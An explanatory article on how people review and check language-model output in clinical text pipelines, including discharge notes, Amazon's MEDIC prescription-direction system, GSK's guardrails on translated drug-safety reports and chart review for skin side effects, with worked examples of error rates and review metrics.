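# Human oversight of language models that process clinical text

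## How a clinical text pipeline works and where a person can check it

Clinical text is the writing produced in medical care, such as visit notes, discharge summaries, prescription directions and replies to patients. Hospitals, pharmacies, drug companies and disease registries now use large language models to write some of this text and to extract facts from the rest. These models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and generate new text on request. The model is usually one part of a clinical text pipeline, a sequence of software and human steps that turns clinical text or speech into a note, message, summary or database entry. In the last step, a person often reads and approves the result.

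With a clinician in the loop, an output takes effect only after a clinician approves or corrects it. Supporters of this approach hold that interpretation and final judgement must stay with clinicians, and *A roadmap for medical large language models* takes this position. Critics doubt that the reviewer catches enough errors to deserve that trust. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, cite decades of research that found people unreliable at supervising automated systems over long periods.

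### One discharge note, step by step

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman, has spent five days in hospital with worsening heart failure. Before admission she took 40 mg of furosemide, a drug that clears excess fluid, once a day. The ward team raised this to 40 mg twice a day. They also stopped the ibuprofen she took for her knee, because it can worsen heart failure and kidney function. One doctor wrote that she needs a blood test within a week. She is going home, and her family doctor needs a discharge note.

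This hospital runs a hybrid pipeline, which combines a language model with other software. The first step is an extractor, a narrow program or small model that pulls named items, such as a dose or a diagnosis, out of text. It scans the ward notes and fills a table with each drug, dose and frequency. According to *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), extractors built on keywords and fixed patterns do well when everyone fills in the same rigid form, but struggle with negation, timing and facts that depend on another paragraph. Here the admission note lists ibuprofen, and the decision to stop it appears in a different note three days later, so the extractor enters ibuprofen as a current drug.

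The next step is retrieval, which searches the patient record or a reference source for passages and gives them to the model with its task. For this patient, it returns a cardiology letter from last year that explains why her heart is weak, which the ward notes never mention. It could just as well have returned a medication list from two years ago. If the list came without its date, nothing in the passage would show that it was old. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* warns that retrieval errors can contribute to wrong output.

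The model now writes a draft from a template, the drug table, the cardiology letter and the ward notes. The furosemide entry is correct. The draft lists ibuprofen among the drugs to continue, as the table did. It also includes a cardiology appointment in two weeks that nobody has booked, and it omits the blood test.

Fixed rules called guardrails then check the draft automatically, blocking or flagging any output that breaks a set condition. One rule compares every drug in the draft with the hospital's prescribing chart and blocks the ibuprofen line because the chart shows a stop date. Other rules check that each dose is within a normal range and that no required field is empty. These rules let the appointment through because "two weeks" is a valid entry in a follow-up field. They also do nothing about the blood test, which would need a rule that someone had thought of in advance.

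At the end of a long shift, a doctor opens the draft, can't recall any cardiology appointment, deletes the line and signs. That error was a near miss, which means someone corrected it before it reached the patient. The signed document still omits the blood test, so the family doctor will not learn about it.

Real pipelines arrange these parts differently. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested a discharge-summary system in Kyoto in which the language model itself extracts the information and the results go into a template. Some designers don't let the model handle certain facts. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in Taiwan whose model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. Its developers tightened the instructions and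 required a nurse to confirm every note. They still judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so the software now shows vital signs directly from the record.

Adding a step to the pipeline does not always help. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a model break consultation transcripts into short facts before it wrote the notes. Across 25 consultations, the model made 25 serious invented statements with this step, compared with 4 when it used a structured prompt without it.

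### Hallucinations, omissions and the trail behind a note

The invented appointment is a hallucination, a statement in the output that the source does not support. The missing blood test is an omission, a clinically relevant fact in the source that the output leaves out. The ibuprofen line is a hallucination if the source is the whole record, which shows that the team stopped the drug, but a faithful copy if the source is the table that the model received. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate therefore has to decide which source to check the output against.

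Published definitions of hallucination differ. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which publishes guidance on drug safety, defines a hallucination as authoritative-looking content that is in fact incorrect or misleading. This definition depends on whether the content is true, not on whether the source supports it. If the cardiology clinic happened to have a slot for our patient in two weeks, the sentence in the draft would be true but unsupported, so it would be a hallucination under the earlier definition but not under the CIOMS one. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares the output with a reference text, so a fact that the reference leaves out can count as a hallucination even when the chart contains it.

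The unit of counting matters even more, because a low error rate per sentence can still mean frequent errors per note. Asgari and colleagues had doctors check 12,999 sentences in 450 drafted notes. The doctors found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), or roughly two for every five notes. They also found that the drafts had left out 3.45% of the sentences in the consultation transcripts. They classed an error as major if it could change diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions were major. Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major, but they were so much more common that they made up most of the major errors.

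*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found a similar pattern among physicians who used a summary tool inside a live record system. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations. One hallucination described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate". Omissions are also harder to catch, because the reviewer has to go back to the record to find them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

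Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. If the doctor in the example had never heard of the blood test, signing the note was an ordinary oversight, but if she had ordered the test herself that morning and still let the draft stand, automation bias is a good explanation. Hunton and colleagues think fluent prose makes this worse, because a confidently phrased answer can make a clinician feel that an unresolved question is settled and reduce the unease that normally prompts a second look.

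Provenance is a recorded link from a statement in the output to the source passage behind it, and it remains after the doctor signs the note. The doctor could click on "furosemide 40 mg twice daily" and land on the chart entry. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* links key details in heart-failure summaries to source documents in this way. Provenance helps a good deal with hallucinations, because an invented appointment has no source to link to. It helps much less with omissions, because a statement missing from the note has no link to click.

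Auditability is how far someone can later reconstruct what the system read, what it produced, what the reviewer changed and why. Even an entirely correct note can be hard to audit. If the hospital keeps only the signed note, nobody can tell six months later that the model invented an appointment that a doctor then removed, or whether a missing blood test was lost during drafting or during the doctor's edits. To answer such questions, Chen and colleagues write, a pipeline would have to store the versions of the model, prompt, output format and retrieval sources for each run, identifiers for the input, the results of the automatic checks, and every human edit, linked to the passage that justified it.

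### Four places for a person

The doctor in the example approved every output, and nothing took effect without her signature. This is the most familiar position for a reviewer, but it also takes the most work, and the reviewer has to read a long run of mostly correct drafts. CIOMS points here to the low-prevalence effect, which is that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones. As a model improves and its errors become rarer, reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them.

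Under selective review, a person checks only the outputs that a rule or an uncertainty score has flagged, and the rest go through unreviewed. Chen and colleagues list typical triggers, including a failed format check, low confidence, and an input unlike those the developers tested. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for medical summaries that flags single sentences. The hospital chooses how much risk of a missed error it will tolerate, and the software uses local examples to set its flagging threshold to match. At one moderate setting, it flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences, depending on document type, and those contained 83% to 95% of the hallucinations. Checking for likely omissions required far more reading. For long, heavily compressed documents, the software had to flag 62% to 72% of the source sentences for review.

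A hospital can also let notes go out and audit a sample afterwards. This gives it an estimate of the error rate and a warning when that rate rises, but doesn't help a patient whose note has already gone out unless that note is in the sample. The estimate also depends on how well the auditor spots errors. If 5% of notes contain an error and the auditor spots 30% of those errors, the estimated error rate will be about 1.5%.

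People can instead validate the system once, before use. They run it on a test set for which experts have already determined the correct answers, compare its outputs with those answers, and decide whether it is good enough. No one then checks individual outputs. However, the result applies only to the version of the system and the kind of text that were tested. CIOMS recommends monitoring a system after launch, even if it outperformed people in validation, and running extra checks on whatever changed in each update.

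CIOMS sorts these positions using terms common in the field. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle, while a human on the loop takes part in design and monitors the system as it runs. The four positions can also be combined, and CIOMS describes starting with a high share of human review and reducing it as confidence grows. *From API to Action*, which compares models at extracting data from clinical trial protocols, suggests automation with a human audit for simple classifications and targeted review for complex items, where different models occasionally make the same error. *Balancing Innovation and Control* proposes tying the amount of oversight to the potential harm to patients, because checking every output isn't always practical or necessary. Some laws limit the choice by requiring review.

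### Measuring a checker

Choosing among these positions requires numbers, and the same few measures appear throughout the literature, all calculated from a table of counts. The table below uses invented counts for a hospital that produces 1,000 notes, 50 of them wrong, and an automatic checker that flags 200 for review.

| | Note is wrong | Note is right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
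| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of wrong notes that the checker flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of right notes that it doesn't flag, here 790 of 950, or 83%. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that point to a real error, here 40 of 200, or 20%. So a checker with respectable sensitivity and specificity still raises four false alarms for every true one, because right notes outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, and wrongly flagging even 17% of them produces 160 false alarms.

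The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity: 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). Here that is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 1.0, or 0.32. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a system can't get a high F1 by flagging everything. F1 also weights precision and sensitivity equally, which is a strange assumption if a false alarm takes a minute to read and a missed error leads to a hospital admission.

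Plain accuracy is worse. This checker classifies 830 of 1,000 notes correctly, or 83%. A checker that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table, the checker matches the truth on 83% of notes. A checker that flagged 20% of notes at random would match the truth 77% of the time (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95), so kappa is 0.06 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.26.

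In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), a clinician and an automatic evaluator each judged whether a diagnosis that the researchers had inserted into a record carried over into a model's summary. They agreed on 22 of 24 pairs (92%). Both marked 10 diagnoses as carried over, and the evaluator marked 2 more. Chance agreement is 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.83. The observed agreement is fairly close to the 83% in the earlier hypothetical example, but the kappas are very different.

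A checker can catch every unsafe answer and still raise many false alarms. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) compared an automatic judge with physicians on 120 answers from clinical language models. The judge had a sensitivity of 100%, though this is based on only about eight unsafe answers. Its precision was 15%, because it called 44% of the answers unsafe, while the physicians' majority called 6.7% unsafe.

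All of these measures also assume that somebody knows which notes are wrong. The same researchers threw out one physician's labels on a second set of answers. That physician had called 88% of them unsafe, compared with 6% in the first set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items. Careful reviewers disagree too. When Bedi and colleagues treated one clinician's list of omissions as correct and scored another's against it, F1 was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 for notes from doctor–patient conversations, so it seems unreasonable to expect much better from software.

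### How many errors remain after review

Let E be the number of erroneous outputs, c the share of them that go to a reviewer, and d the catch rate, the share of erroneous outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer corrects or rejects. Reviewers see E·c of the errors and catch E·c·d of them. What remains is

E(1 − c·d)

In the same invented hospital, E is 50. If clinicians review all 1,000 notes, c is 1. At a catch rate of 30%, 50 × (1 − 0.3) = 35 signed notes are still wrong.

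If clinicians instead review only the 200 flagged notes, which include 40 of the 50 wrong notes, c is 0.8, the checker's sensitivity. If the catch rate rises to 60%, 50 × (1 − 0.48) = 26 wrong notes remain, fewer than under full review, and clinicians read only a fifth as many notes. If it stays at 30%, 38 remain, so selective review saves time but leaves three more wrong notes than full review. The two approaches leave the same number when the catch rate under selective review is 37.5%. Even perfect reviewers would leave 10 wrong notes, because the checker doesn't flag them.

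The comparison therefore depends on whether flagging makes people better at catching errors. One reason to expect this is that one flagged note in five is wrong, compared with one in twenty overall, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Another is that a clinician with 200 notes to read can spend more time on each. In a preliminary study by Bedi and colleagues, which covered 75 reviews, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3% with the software's help. But four flags in five are false alarms, so reviewers may learn to dismiss flags without checking the notes carefully. Because d can't be inferred from a pipeline's design, someone has to measure it, preferably by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers correct.

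The formula counts a misspelt street name the same as a tenfold overdose. It also leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce. They can delete a true statement that they don't remember, or replace a correct dose with a wrong one. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that reviewers introduce an error into one in every hundred correct notes they open. Reviewing all thousand notes exposes 950 correct ones to that risk and adds about 9.5 errors, for a total of 44.5, which is only about a tenth below the original 50. Selective review exposes only 160 correct notes and adds 1.6 errors.

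## Prescription directions and drug safety reports: rules that stop the model

In the heart-failure example, a fixed rule blocked one line of the draft but let the rest of the note through. A stricter rule can stop the software from producing anything, so a person has to do the whole job. Amazon's online pharmacy has tested a pipeline with this kind of rule for the directions on medicine labels, and the drug company GSK has tested one for reports of side effects.

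### From a prescriber's shorthand to a medicine label

Every prescription includes directions for the patient, such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". Prescribers often write them in abbreviations and jargon, so at Amazon Pharmacy a technician retypes them in plain language and a pharmacist checks the result before the order goes out. A small mistake in the directions can be fatal. For example, some patients take methotrexate once a week, and if their directions are mistyped as "once daily", their blood cell counts can collapse.

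*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC ("medication direction copilot"), which turns shorthand prescription directions into plain-language drafts. The team split this job into three stages and used a language model only for the middle one, rather than training a single model to do the whole job.

In the first stage, hundreds of pattern rules expand abbreviations and fix common typing errors. For example, "tk 1 tab po qd for pain" (an invented entry) becomes "take 1 tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

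The second stage is an extractor made from DistilBERT, a small language model that here only labels words. It marks the verb (take), the dose (1 tablet), the route (by mouth), the frequency (once daily) and any extra information (for pain). Pharmacy specialists labelled 1,000 real directions by hand, and the team then recombined the labelled pieces into 10,000 artificial ones. Training on the 1,000 alone gave an F1 score of about 0.70, and the artificial directions raised it above 0.99. In a test on another 10,000 artificial directions, the extractor mislabelled 6 of 160,484 items. This result overstates the extractor's accuracy because the team made the test directions the same way as the training ones.

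The extractor is meant to copy exactly what the prescriber wrote, including mistakes. The third stage makes corrections as it assembles the direction from the extracted items and a drug catalogue, which combines two public US drug databases with Amazon's own records. If the prescriber left out the route and the catalogue has one for that drug, the software adds it. The software then applies five guardrails, any of which can stop the output.

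| What halts the output | Example |
|---|---|
| An extracted item conflicts with the catalogue | "apply" for a drug that comes as a tablet |
| An item has more than one value | one tablet in the morning and two at bedtime |
| There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one | "one tablet daily" |
| There is no frequency | "take one tablet by mouth" |
| There is no dose, for a tablet or capsule | "take by mouth daily" |

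When a guardrail halts the output, the technician types the directions without help. Otherwise the technician sees a suggestion and can accept, edit or ignore it. The pharmacist checks every order.

These rules test whether a direction is complete and whether it agrees with the catalogue, but a wrong direction can pass both tests. Suppose a faulty pattern rule in the first stage expanded the abbreviation for "weekly" to "daily". A methotrexate direction would still have one verb, one dose and one frequency, so it would pass unless the catalogue listed a weekly frequency for that drug. The rules also use no information about the patient, though newer guardrails do. In *MedGuardBench* (2026), models trained to judge a prescription against the patient's profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than models trained the same way without profiles.

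MEDIC also checks what the technician types. It runs the prescriber's text and the typed text through the first two stages, compares them item by item and flags any difference while the technician is still working. It flagged 95.1% of 795 past errors that pharmacists had sent back. The test included only errors, so it measured sensitivity but not how often MEDIC flags correct entries.

The suggestions and the flags depend on the same two stages, so one error can get past both. If a faulty rule puts "daily" in the suggestion and the technician accepts it, the software makes the same mistake when it processes the prescription again, so the two versions match and no flag is raised. In Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk*, the paediatrician Daniel Tawfik compares safety systems to slices of Swiss cheese, where an error reaches the patient only if the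 holes line up. The suggestions and the flags have some of the same holes, so the technician and the pharmacist are the only real checks on that kind of error.

### The better writer had more near misses

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction themselves. One was T5, a text-to-text model they trained on 1.5 million pairs of prescribers' entries and pharmacist-approved directions. The other was Claude 2.1, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which they gave up to ten examples in its prompt.

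T5 scored slightly higher than MEDIC on standard measures of how closely an output matches a reference text. But those scores barely change when "every 4 hours" becomes "every 12 hours", so reviewers also read the suggestions for 1,200 real prescriptions and counted the ones that would cause a near miss if a technician used them.

The best version of Claude had 4.38 times as many near misses as MEDIC (95% confidence interval 3.13 to 6.64), and T5 had 1.51 times as many (1.03 to 2.31). But MEDIC halted on roughly 20% of the prescriptions. In the other 80%, T5 had 0.58 times as many near misses as MEDIC (0.33 to 0.92).

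Amazon keeps the actual counts confidential, but the table gives them as ratios, with MEDIC's total set to 100. These ratios are enough to work out where the errors occurred.

| Near misses (MEDIC's total = 100) | Where MEDIC gave a suggestion (about 80%) | Where MEDIC halted (about 20%) | All prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| T5 | 58 | 93 | 151 |

So T5 wrote better directions than MEDIC wherever both of them wrote one. It lost overall because about 62% of its near misses fell in the fifth of prescriptions where MEDIC wrote nothing. Its error rate there was roughly six times its rate elsewhere. (Amazon rounded the 80% to the nearest multiple of 20, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 times.)

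Five simple rules that didn't depend on T5 flagged the prescriptions on which T5 did badly. T5's confidence score stayed misleadingly high on these cases. One likely reason is that all 1.5 million of its training examples ended in a finished direction, so it had no example where the right output was nothing. Mohsen Bayati, one of MEDIC's developers, gave Stanford another reason: training doesn't penalise a model much for a small change in wording, even if the change is from "weekly" to "daily".

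The zero in the table leaves out errors by technicians, who still have to write those directions. These prescriptions are presumably harder than average for people too. If technicians working without a suggestion made 51 near misses on them, on the same scale, MEDIC and T5 would tie. T5 produced a little under twice that number.

The same figures suggest that combining the two systems should work better than using either alone. T5 could write the directions, and MEDIC's guardrails could determine which ones to withhold. This would result in 58 near misses, plus any that technicians introduced by hand.

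MEDIC's advantage over T5 is less clear for the most dangerous errors. For wrong doses and frequencies alone, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Pharmacists who rated the severity of each near miss found very few severe ones from either system and no detectable difference between them. Claude 2.1 had 5.87 times as many severe near misses as MEDIC, including an extra insulin dose at bedtime that could have killed the patient. But it dates from 2023, and models have improved so much since then that we can infer little from its results about how a current one would do.

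A separate team, Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025), found a similar trade-off with a somewhat newer model. *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure* tested programs that work out a daily dose from a prescriber's directions. RxSig, a rule-based program that one of the researchers had written earlier, gives no answer if it leaves a number in the text unexplained. It got 6,845 doses right and 71 wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 7,051 right and 179 wrong.

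The overall difference between the two wasn't statistically significant, so the choice depends on whether a wrong dose or a missing one does more harm. GPT-4o extracted 25 mg from "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day", which is half the real dose, whereas a blank would have prompted someone to check the prescription.

A rule that repairs an output is riskier than a rule that halts it. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (2026) describes a system with a safeguard meant to correct doses against the numbers in the surrounding text. The safeguard fixed some doses, but its search window extended into neighbouring lines, and it caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on drugs that the system had named correctly. MEDIC also repairs outputs when it fills gaps from the catalogue, so one wrong catalogue entry could put the same mistake into many suggestions.

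### What a near miss leaves out

After these tests, Amazon replaced its suggestion software, a mix of rules and machine learning, with MEDIC and compared results before and after the change. The rate of near misses in directions fell by 33% (95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). Technicians' adoption of suggestions rose by 28.5%, and their edits to adopted suggestions fell by 44.3%.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the pharmacy, such as the staff or the mix of prescriptions. The suggestions and the flags also went live together, so the 33% can't be credited to either alone. Pais and colleagues report that the flags performed differently in live use than in the earlier test, which they attribute to unpredictable human behaviour, system limits and poor data. They give no figure for live performance because tracking every change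 a technician makes while typing is hard.

I think the outcome measure is a bigger problem. In the live test, a near miss is a direction that a pharmacist judged wrong and sent back. If the pharmacist misses an error, it goes to the patient and doesn't count. (The test on 1,200 prescriptions didn't have this problem, because reviewers looked for errors in every suggestion.)

If pharmacists check every order and catch a fraction d of E erroneous directions, there are E·d near misses, and E(1 − d) errors reach patients. Near misses can therefore fall because there are fewer errors or because pharmacists catch a smaller share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pharmacists at first catch 90 of 100 errors, and that near misses later fall by a third, to 60.

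| | Errors | Catch rate | Near misses | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| After, if the catch rate holds | 67 | 90% | 60 | 7 |
| After, if the catch rate slips | 80 | 75% | 60 | 20 |
| After, if only the catch rate changes | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |

The near-miss rate is the same in the last three rows. In the third row, the software prevents a fifth of all errors, yet twice as many reach patients.

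The last row is far-fetched, but the third is hard to rule out. Because of the low-prevalence effect, a pharmacist who sees fewer mistakes may catch a smaller share of them. Suggestions in neat, standard wording may also look right at a glance even when the dose is wrong.

There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Pais and colleagues argue that fewer errors mean less rework and less fatigue. Tawfik's unpublished research is consistent with this: a health worker's risk of error rose by about 3% for every five hours of work. The team also argues that near misses have similar root causes to the errors that reach patients, and Bayati calls them a proxy for errors. Near misses are a reasonable proxy if the catch rate stays constant, but the study didn't measure that rate.

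Pharmacists miss some errors. Pais and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that supports a dispensing error rate of 1.5% in US community pharmacies, though that rate includes errors of every kind. Amazon could measure how many errors its pharmacists catch by planting known errors or by having a second pharmacist re-read a sample of the orders that passed.

People can easily miss this distinction when they summarise the study. In a July 2025 talk, *Gen AI Applications in Amazon Pharmacy*, Chen and Pais described the result as a 33% reduction in "medication direction errors". That wording is correct only if the catch rate stayed the same.

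Missed errors also stay out of the process that improves MEDIC. During the live test, a suggestion went into a review queue if the technician rejected it or edited it heavily, or if it later led to a near miss. Queued cases were easy to audit because the queue stored the output of every intermediate stage, so specialists could see which stage had failed and correct the catalogue or the training data. But a wrong suggestion that both the technician and the pharmacist accepted did not enter the queue.

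### GSK's checks on translated safety reports

Drug companies collect reports of suspected side effects from around the world, and their safety staff read them for signs of new dangers. GSK has more than 4 million of these reports. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that turns Japanese reports, which mix free text and coded fields, into English narratives. The team built it by training mT5-xl, a multilingual model, on 131,037 past GSK reports in four languages, along with general translation examples.

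If a model invents a mention of liver failure in the English version of a Japanese drug safety report, safety staff may waste a lot of work investigating a danger that doesn't exist. The team treated an invented or mistranslated drug name as a "never event", a term borrowed from hospital safety for a serious error that is entirely preventable and so should never happen.

They also distinguished hard guardrails, which give a yes-or-no result, from soft guardrails, which give a score that someone has to interpret or compare with a threshold. By this definition, all five of MEDIC's rules are hard. GSK's prototype has one hard guardrail and two soft ones.

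**The distance check** is a soft guardrail that runs before translation and looks for documents that aren't side-effect reports. The software uses the model to turn each document into a list of numbers, then measures how far this list is from those of the most similar reports in the training data. A large distance means the document is unlike anything the model was trained on.

The researchers tested this check on 25 stray documents, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports. Its AUROC was 0.80, meaning that a randomly chosen stray document would have a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine report 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

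That seems too weak for automatic rejection. The team suggests that a company could use the distance either to discard a document or to flag it for review. A flagged report still reaches a person, but if the software discards a genuine report, no later reviewer can catch the mistake.

**The dictionary check** is the hard guardrail. After translation, the software searches both texts for drug names from GSK's dictionary and compares the two lists, treating a brand name and its generic name as the same drug. If the Japanese report mentions paracetamol and the English version mentions ibuprofen instead, the lists differ, and the case leaves the normal process to be corrected. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check caught every drug name the model had invented.

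Twenty cases is a small sample, and the method is known to miss some misspelt drug names. It catches a name that the model misspells throughout the translation, because the correct name then appears only in the Japanese text. But if the model also spells the name correctly somewhere in the translation, the check finds a match and misses the misspelling. Hakim and colleagues found errors of this kind.

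Judging from its design, the method would also miss other errors. If the reporter misspelt the drug and the model copied the misspelling, neither text would contain a name from the dictionary. The same would happen with an invented drug name. If the translation swapped the drug the reporter suspected with another the patient was taking, both names would still appear in both texts.

Misspellings are common in this kind of data. *Cross-national pharmacovigilance of drug-induced intestinal obstruction* notes that the US and Japanese side-effect databases contain brand names, abbreviations and misspellings, because reports come from consumers and lawyers as well as health professionals. Dictionaries are also incomplete. *Enhancing adverse drug reaction data quality in Canada* describes a pipeline that can't match products missing from its reference lists, and newer or foreign drugs are the most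 likely to be missing. The side effects of newer drugs are also the least well known.

GSK's software ran the same comparison on side effects, using a standard medical dictionary. This worked less well because many side effects have ordinary names that people phrase in different ways. Even in the existing human translations, side-effect terms often had no match. A hard guardrail on these terms would stop many correct translations.

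The second soft guardrail, **token entropy**, is meant to direct the reviewer's attention. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability p to each possible next token. The entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, is high when the probability is spread over many options. It is 1 bit for two equally likely options, and about 0.08 bits when one of the two has a probability of 99%. The software highlights the highest-entropy tokens in red, on the theory that the model is most likely to be wrong where it is least certain.

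Contrary to expectation, translations that experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, and the difference was statistically significant. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may be more confident when it is wrong.

Their test averaged entropy over each whole report, so the red words within a report may still be more error-prone than the rest. However, the highlighting is relative to each text, so a perfect translation gets about as much red as a terrible one. The researchers showed one example of the display but didn't test whether it helps reviewers find errors. It might even make reviewers miss errors if they skim the parts that aren't red.

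T5's confidence score had failed in a similar way at the pharmacy. In both projects, the checks that worked best compared the output with something outside the model, either a drug catalogue or the source text. Two older models aren't enough for a general rule, though, and the sentence-flagging software that Bedi and colleagues tested did much better.

Experts judged only 73 of 210 translations (35%) clinically accurate. They found a wrong or missing side effect or outcome in 71% of them, a wrong date or time in 64%, and a wrong drug name or other drug information in 60%. The sample favoured serious cases, which may be harder than average. The training examples were also uneven. When bilingual experts checked the contractor's English versions of the same 210 reports, they judged only 60% correct.

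With error rates this high, a person would have to check every translation anyway, but Hakim and colleagues argue that the dictionary check is still worth having. A reviewer who corrects an invented drug name may later remember the invented version as true, so it is better if the reviewer never sees it. An auditor can also verify the check's result, because anyone who has both texts and the dictionary can run it again and get the same one.

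### Later deployments and studies

Both projects used models that were small or old by the standards of 2024, and there is little evidence yet on how the designs perform with newer models. In their 2025 talk, Chen and Pais repeated MEDIC's 2024 figures and added no new ones. The GSK study appeared in a journal in 2025, still as a proof of concept.

*Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety, including MEDIC. It found few tests of a system at more than one institution and few studies of live use. Two reviewers rated the studies independently, and one judged the evaluation design to be at high risk of bias in 58 of them, the other in 63.

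Some newer systems let a general-purpose model write the text directly. *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care* had 62 health professionals rate instructions from three such systems. ChatGPT-4.0 had a median score of 88.4. A much smaller open model scored 79.9 when it could retrieve passages from patient leaflets and 66.5 when it couldn't, though the difference between those two wasn't statistically significant. The study used made-up scenarios, so it couldn't measure how many errors a pharmacist would have had to catch.

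Drug companies have also started using such models for routine paperwork. Benaïche (2025) reports that a ChatGPT-based tool made a drug safety department more efficient after only two hours of staff training. According to Kim and colleagues, the department used the tool to draft letters about individual cases.

GSK staff have since tested a commercial model on a different task. *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, August 2026) describes giving the model 89 published articles that a specialist had already assessed. The model identified all 25 abstracts that contained a reportable side effect and raised no false alarms. Its summaries of the full articles were accurate for 84 of the 89, and the errors came from complicated tables. The batch took 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person.

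The setup was much simpler than the 2024 prototype. Software sent each text to the model with a prompt, and people checked the answers afterwards. Glaser and colleagues see an opportunity to gradually move away from human review of every article, though in some countries this would also depend on what regulators accept. Their sample is too small to justify that yet, because finding 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 11%. Without a reviewer, nobody would see the reports the model missed.

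## Finding drug side effects in charts: a reviewer who sees the retrieved evidence

GSK receives a safety report only after someone has noticed a possible side effect and written it down. Many other side effects appear only in patients' charts, so researchers have to read the notes to count them. This is slow when the drugs are immune checkpoint inhibitors, which treat cancer by helping the immune system attack tumours but sometimes lead it to attack healthy organs too. The skin is often one of the first organs affected. But a patient with a rash may also have an infection, an antibiotic allergy or old eczema, so the reader has to work out what caused the rash as well as find it.

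*Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework* (Lu, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, that helps with both tasks. It gives a reviewer a yes-or-no verdict on whether the drug caused a skin reaction, along with the passages from the notes that support the verdict.

### From the chart to a verdict

The software starts with a patient's notes from two weeks before the first dose to two years and 90 days after it. It removes duplicated and boilerplate text and splits the rest into chunks, which are short passages grouped by meaning. It then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar lists.

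Two searches look for relevant chunks. The semantic search compares meanings, so it can find "itchy red patches on both arms" even without the word "rash". The keyword search looks for exact terms, which helps with rare disease names. A specialist helped choose the keywords, which cover common ways of describing and denying skin reactions.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then receives one prompt, the synthesiser, to weigh the retrieved passages and reach a verdict, and a second, the critic, to check that verdict for internal consistency. The reviewer sees the result with its excerpts and can accept it, change it or check further.

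The critic works from the retrieved passages, so it can't detect a relevant note that the search missed. Suppose a patient phones the clinic about itchy patches, while every visit note that spring contains the template line "Skin: no rash". If the search returns the visit notes but not the record of the call, the synthesiser concludes that the patient had no rash, the critic finds no inconsistency, and the reviewer sees only excerpts that support the wrong conclusion.

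Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline with and without the critic, but their article does not quantify the difference. Two similar projects give some idea of what a second check adds. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six immune side effects in the same hospital group, including inflammation of the skin, lungs and heart. Their software runs the detection step three times and uses a "judge" prompt to settle disagreements. This gave an F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.78 for a single run, and roughly doubled the cost to 2.1 cents per note.

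*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate critic on a different task, which was to find warning signs of bowel cancer in younger adults' notes. Its verifier checks each answer against the full note and sends doubtful ones back for correction. Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, while recall stayed at about 0.70. The process corrected 98 labels and changed 35 correct labels to wrong ones.

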